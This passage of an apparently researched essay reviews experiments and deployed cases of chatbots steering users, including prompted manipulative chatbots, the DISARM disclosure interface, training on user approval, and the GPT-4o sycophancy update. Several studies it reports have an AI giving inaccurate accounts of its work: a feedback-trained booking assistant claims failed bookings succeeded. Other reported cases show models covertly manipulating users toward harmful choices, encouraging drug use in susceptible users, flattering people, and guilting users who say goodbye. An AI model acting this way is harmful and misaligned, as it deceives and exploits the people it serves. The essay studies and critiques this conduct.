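*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral chatbot, which the DeepMind experiments lacked. Each of the 233 participants worked through three hypothetical financial or emotional problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The product in a harmful option might not exist, exceed the budget, or look cheap but come with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o.

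The manipulative chatbot scored 100 points if the user chose one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and 0 for the good one. A second manipulative chatbot had the same scoring and a list of established psychological tactics.

In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the first manipulative chatbot and 28.3 per cent with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. People switched to the good option in 5 per cent of financial cases with the first manipulative chatbot, compared with 32 per cent with the neutral one. The list of tactics made little difference.

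Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the financial problems, 13 per cent of those who used the first manipulative chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, as did 29 per cent of those who used the one with the list of tactics. The extra tactics may therefore have made the goal easier to notice without making the chatbot more effective.

This is better evidence that the goal itself matters, because every participant talked to a chatbot. The effects are large, but each of the six groups had only about 39 people, and their choices had no real consequences for them. Participants made many switches to harmful options even after talking to the neutral chatbot, so a poor choice after a conversation doesn't by itself show that the chatbot had a hidden goal.

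### Planning for a reaction or just arguing

A chatbot can change people's minds by predicting how they will react and choosing its policy accordingly, as a Stackelberg leader does, or just by making the strongest case for its side. Most of these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The chatbot with only a covert goal in the DeepMind experiments needed only arguments for one side. Sabour and colleagues came closer to testing a leader. Their manipulative chatbots had a payoff for each outcome and instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, wishes and emotions before replying. The one that also had a list of tactics created false urgency mainly in financial conversations and appealed more to pleasant feelings in emotional ones. Because both manipulative chatbots were told to reason about the user, the experiment doesn't show whether that reasoning helped. The payoffs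 also only described the goal, and the model never learned which replies had earned them.

The strongest known persuasive effects seem to come from argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems kept their advantage after the experts got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have said at key moments.

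The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they could produce quickly. After the coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human speed and human-length messages. This suggests that a model can be very persuasive without anticipating the other person's reactions unusually well. An assistant that also anticipated those reactions well might be more persuasive still, but these experiments don't test that.

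In the theory, the leader can be whoever chooses the assistant's policy, so the planning need not happen inside the model. The clearest example is *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In interviews with 12 people, the researchers found that their first manipulative chatbot was too obvious, so they made it subtler for the main experiment. They also chose statements for it on which an earlier chatbot had shifted beliefs the most. The researchers thus chose a policy for the reaction it would cause, which is one of the tests for steering, although they did so to study protection against manipulation.

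The chatbot also followed a fixed rule for responding to the user. Before each reply, it considered the user's latest message and chose at most one tactic and one hidden incentive to pursue. It backed off when the user resisted.

### Predicting how far people will move

To lead well, an assistant or its provider must be able to predict how users will react. Shen and colleagues tested this ability by giving four language models the transcript of each conversation and the user's initial belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then asking them to predict the final belief.

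The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the manipulation detectors' results, but the typical (root-mean-square) error was still 20 to 22 points. Actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. Information about the person's background and personality did not consistently improve the predictions.

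The models predicted best when the chatbot had a harmful goal and tailored its replies to the user, with GPT-4o's correlation reaching 0.54. They predicted worst when the chatbot tailored its replies but had a benevolent goal. Shen and colleagues suggest that blatant strategies have more predictable effects. If so, subtle steering would be harder for auditors to assess and for the provider to optimise.

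Poor predictions about individuals matter less to a provider with millions of users, because many of the errors cancel out. On average, the models' predictions were off by less than three points in either direction. But a provider choosing between two policies would need to know which one moves people further, and Shen and colleagues didn't test that. Their models were also given the finished conversation, whereas a leader has to predict the reaction before choosing what to say.

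Simply measuring the reaction, as the machine in the third cursor experiment did, may therefore be easier than predicting it.

### Telling users what the chatbot is doing

Smith and colleagues also tested whether disclosure protects people. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. When someone wanted to manage their money better, for example, the chatbot's goal was to push them towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants used DISARM, an interface that exposes the chatbot's tactics.

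After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and identified the type of pressure in that reply. From then on, it put a small tag under each reply that used a tactic. Users could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted and read an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the DISARM interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent. Participants who used DISARM also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, and were less inclined to act on its advice.

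This fits the effect of reliable labels in the recommendation game. DISARM's labels were unusually reliable because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. A tool working only from the text would probably do much worse. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model barely agreed with either.

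The interface disclosed both the tactics and the hidden incentives, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Flattery might become less effective once users recognise it, or users might discount the chatbot's advice once they know its incentives. A warning without either detail might have worked as well, but Smith and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't test how false alarms affect users of an honest assistant.

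The 12-point difference between the groups is a better guide than the 78 per cent. The system offered participants topics on which their initial belief and confidence were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same statement again. This could have added a few points to the change in both groups but would not explain the gap between them. Some participants may also have reported less change because they didn't want to seem gullible after being warned.

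Users of DISARM challenged the chatbot's motives in under 5 per cent of their messages, and in about 40 per cent they carried on without resistance. Those who did this more often tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal, although they may have been more open to the advice from the start. Participants in both groups also ended the study with less trust in AI assistants in general, which suggests that one manipulative assistant can damage the reputation of others.

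### Short conversations and simulated users

In the recommendation game, the user's main protection is to check elsewhere. The experiments mostly removed this option. Akbulut and colleagues didn't let participants in the policy task leave the browser window, so they couldn't discover that the campaign groups were invented. The products in the finance and health tasks, and in Sabour and colleagues' purchases, were fictitious, so participants couldn't find independent reviews. People who can compare prices or ask a friend may be harder to steer.

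The conversations were also too short for users to learn the assistant's policy or for a reputation to form. In the experiments with hidden goals, the researchers measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted. Participants were volunteers, mostly recruited online for pay, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the experiments could also underestimate the effects, because the researchers avoided extreme situations for ethical reasons and nobody used the same assistant for months, as real users do.

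The researchers gave the chatbots their hidden goals through prompts. The experiments show what a model can do when given such a goal, but not how often providers give models hidden goals or whether training produces similar goals by itself.

Simulated users would allow much longer and harsher tests, because no real person could be harmed. Akbulut and colleagues also had language models play participants with different levels of expertise and resistance in policy conversations. The chatbot told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 64.5 per cent of its replies to these simulated participants, compared with 30.3 per cent of its replies to real people. For the chatbot given only a covert goal, the figures were 22.3 and 8.8 per cent.

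Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants converse differently from real ones. They also note that in simulations they were able to prompt the chatbot more aggressively than would have been acceptable with real people, which could account for part of the gap. Either way, the simulated cue rates are a poor estimate of what real users would see.

The gap also matters for anyone who optimises an assistant against simulated users, because a policy that works on them may fail on real people. Dezfouli and colleagues built their simulated person from records of human behaviour and then tested their adversary on real people. A language model told to play a hesitant customer has not been fitted to such records, and the policy optimised against it has not been tested on real people.

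## What is known about deployed assistants

Akbulut and colleagues, among others, tested chatbots whose prompts gave them hidden goals. A provider can steer users without writing such a goal. If it trains its assistant on users' approval, or on how long they stay, the training keeps whichever ways of answering produce those reactions. The machine in the third cursor experiment adjusted its rule in a similar way, by measuring the value of its own cost function.

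Evidence that an assistant influenced its users, or that its provider gained, is not enough to pass the selection test for steering, and outsiders rarely see how a provider chose its policy.

### Training on users' reactions

The best-documented case is Chai Research's companion app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made the app's chatbots more engaging. It used signals from users' conversations to train a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, and the app rejected the chatbot's low-scoring drafts. In A/B tests, which gave different versions of the app to groups of 10,000 new users, this filter made the average conversation up to 70 per cent longer and raised retention by more than 30 per cent.

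This passes all four tests for steering. The company wanted people to come back, while users presumably wanted a good conversation. The company set up the filter in advance, chose it for its effect on users, compared users who had it with a group that didn't, and gained from it. But users may have gained too, since a chatbot that was more enjoyable to talk to would have produced the same figures.

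*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar test on a chatbot in public use. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would give a message a "Love" reaction, and used the prediction as a reward in training. They randomly assigned users to the original chatbot or to one of two versions that gave this reward more weight. The more weight it had, the more Love reactions users left. The chatbot's tone also became more positive and "bubbly", and the version that gave the reward the most weight began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to leave Love reactions when they say goodbye. Ending conversations early probably served neither the users nor the provider.

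Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how much worse the results could be if some users approve of harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied each user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the approved replies more likely and the others less likely.

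Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking assistant's tool failed out of the user's sight, the assistant claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users approved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

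An example with invented numbers shows why the other 98 per cent of users don't prevent this. Suppose sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 60 per cent of all users, while encouragement gets one from 90 per cent of susceptible users and 20 per cent of the rest. Encouraging everyone would cut average approval to 21.4 per cent, but encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it to 60.6 per cent. Training adjusts the chatbot to each kind of conversation, so the other users' disapproval doesn't stop it from learning to encourage the susceptible ones.

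A provider that looked only at average approval would take the targeted version for a slight improvement. It would need more than 50,000 rated conversations with each version for the difference in approval to reach twice its standard error.

Safeguards worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the assistant instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

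Williams and colleagues chose how their simulated users would give feedback, so the experiment shows how training on such feedback affects a model, not how often real people give it. They argue that a small minority of users giving such feedback would be enough to produce the effect. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the real people who evaluated them.

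### What users of Claude approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about real users' approval. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

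Severe cases were rare. In 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, Claude's replies could have seriously distorted the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. In 0.048 per cent, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 per cent, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for such harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

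Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was not higher when users had acted against their values, and many of these users expressed regret. Ratings seem to reflect only the harm that users notice.

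Some real users therefore approve of answers that may harm them. To find out whether training would reinforce such answers, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers and generated 32 replies to each. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set did not change the share of harmful answers much.

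This is evidence against strong selection for such answers, at least by that preference model, though the model didn't penalize them either. The prompts were artificial, and the language model used to classify the replies sometimes gave similar ones different labels.

The innocent explanation is also strong here, because most users asked for validation or a moral verdict, Claude provided it, and they rarely objected. An assistant that agrees too readily may still serve its users badly, even if nobody selected the agreement for its effect on them.

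The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how the same people would have reacted to other replies. Troubling conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase came from new models, a change in who gave ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in Claude.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, in an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the old version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

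A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

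A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage and released the update because of the users' positive response.

OpenAI's account therefore shows that approval affected the choice of policy twice, in training and before release. The evidence for the other claims is weaker. OpenAI said that users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but it published no figures on whether the update changed what users did. It is also doubtful that the company gained, since it withdrew the update within days and had to explain itself publicly.

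The flattery looks like a side effect of training. OpenAI says it didn't intend the flattery, which its Model Spec explicitly discourages, but the selection test doesn't require intent.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's aim differed from its users' aim. The company wanted people to like the update, and at first they did. OpenAI admitted, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In terms of the cursor experiments, OpenAI had compared two rules before users had settled on their response to either.

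### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most earn more the longer people use them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. They held 200 short conversations on each app, said goodbye, and recorded the reply. GPT-4o wrote the user's side and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, so only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells".

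Five of the apps answered an average of 37.4 per cent of goodbyes with emotional manipulation. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did it.

De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect of such replies on 1,161 people who talked to a chatbot built for the study. After 15 minutes the participants said goodbye, got one of six replies at random, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

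| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

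All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. The hint worked mainly by making people curious, and some of the other replies made people angry. None worked by making the conversation more enjoyable. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

The randomised experiment is good evidence of influence, although it took place outside the apps. The evidence that providers gain is weaker. An extra minute or so is worth little if the reply that gained it drives the user away, and the possessive and needy replies made people more inclined to quit. The hint kept people longest and did not significantly raise their intention to quit, so a provider that tested all five would probably choose it. Yet it accounted for only about one in six of the apps' manipulative replies.

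That mix is hard to reconcile with careful selection for engagement. The replies may come partly from fiction and romantic dialogue in a model's training data, where lovers often beg each other to stay. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also picked popular characters, so the sample may reflect users' taste for clingy ones. Chai, which had reported optimising for engagement two years earlier, had the lowest rate of the five.

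De Freitas and colleagues see the contrast with Flourish as a sign that an app's purpose affects its behaviour. The contrast shows that an app can avoid such replies, but the apps differ in too many ways for us to identify the cause.

### Advertising beside the answers

In 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, users on the Free and Go plans may see ads, while those on the Plus and Pro plans don't. Free users can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI promises that it labels the ads clearly, that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it optimises those answers for what is most helpful to the user. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT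 gives you".

If OpenAI keeps this promise, the arrangement resembles the recommendation game with a reliable label. Users can treat the ad as a push and still rely on the answer. According to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*, OpenAI chooses ads partly by how the user has responded to earlier ones, so the ads are selected to some extent for users' reactions. This is ordinary targeted advertising, and it doesn't show that the answers steer anyone.

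Users can't easily check whether the promise holds. The promise also leaves open how OpenAI measures helpfulness. If approval or continued use counts towards it, training could still favor answers that users react well to, even if no advertiser pays. Longer conversations leave more room for ads.

An experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, suggests what a provider might gain by breaking such a promise. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. Some used a search engine and others talked to one of five leading models. The researchers, without telling them, designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

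| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Placed them near the top of search results | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Replacing search with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of participants' choices that were sponsored, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, the share was about a third lower, but only 15 per cent of those participants noticed any bias.

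The warning and labels had no significant effect on people's choices. The sponsored books were chosen at random, unlike the pushed answers in the recommendation game, so a persuaded reader may have lost little or nothing. The stakes were also low. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, more than 60 per cent took the money in every group. People might pay more attention to a label when the stakes are higher, such as when choosing a mortgage.

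Participants who talked to a persuasive chatbot were no more likely to take the dollar than the others. But after learning which books were sponsored, about 5 per cent of them gave up a book they had first decided to keep, compared with about 1 per cent of those who had used search. Most of the sales would still have stood after the sponsorship was disclosed.

The researchers told the models to persuade, so these results show what a sponsored assistant could do, not what ChatGPT does. A labelled ad outside the answer is closer to the neutral placement in the second row, which had a much smaller effect.

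### How the cases score

The table applies the four tests to the deployed systems and adds whether the provider gained.

| Case | Aim differs from users' | Policy fixed in advance | Selected for users' reactions | Users differed from a comparison group | Provider gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's reply filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in retention |
| Training on Love reactions | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, in reactions left | Unclear |
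| GPT-4o update | Debatable | Yes, for a few days | Yes, in part | They seemed to like it, but no figures published | Doubtful |
| Companion apps' farewells | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Yes, but in a laboratory copy | Unclear |
| Troubling Claude conversations | Unclear | Yes | Not shown | No comparison group | Higher ratings only |
| ChatGPT's answers beside ads | Possibly | Promised | Not shown | Not shown | Unknown |

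The two clearest passes come from researchers who published their own A/B tests. This is probably due more to differences in publishing than to differences in steering. If a provider ran the same tests privately, outsiders would see gaps like those in the lower rows.

### The data that would settle the question

To judge selection, researchers would need a provider's records of which signals it rewarded in training, how much weight each had, and which results it used to choose between two versions. OpenAI released part of this information about one update after a public failure. OpenAI could also repeat that update's training without the thumbs-up reward and see whether the flattery disappeared, which would separate the reward's effect from those of the other changes.

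Internal A/B tests can show whether users reacted and whether the provider gained. OpenAI says its tests track ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes how to compare chatbots with a control group on user retention and average time spent per visiting user, and how to track these differences over time. A company that makes such comparisons knows far more about its influence on users than outsiders could learn from transcripts.

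Even providers often lack data on how users fare in the long run. Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations, and Anthropic keeps most conversations for a limited time. A user who regrets a breakup or a purchase may never tell the assistant. Researchers would have to ask users months later or obtain records from shops and other services.

A provider could combine all this in one experiment by randomly giving users one of two versions that differed only in whether training had rewarded engagement, then following them for several months. If people used the engagement-trained version more, better answers would be a plausible explanation if they were also more satisfied with their decisions later, but worse purchases or more regrets would make the extra use look like harmful steering. The provider would need to report results for vulnerable users separately, since Williams and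 colleagues showed how easily an average can hide effects on them.

Outsiders can test some claims without a provider's help. To check whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers, auditors could create many free accounts, opt out of ads on a random half, and ask the same shopping questions on all of them. If advertisers' products came up more often on the accounts with ads, ads would be affecting the answers. If there were no difference, ads might still influence the answers on both kinds of account, because a provider could use the same model for everyone. To rule that out, auditors would also need to compare answers from before and after a company started advertising.
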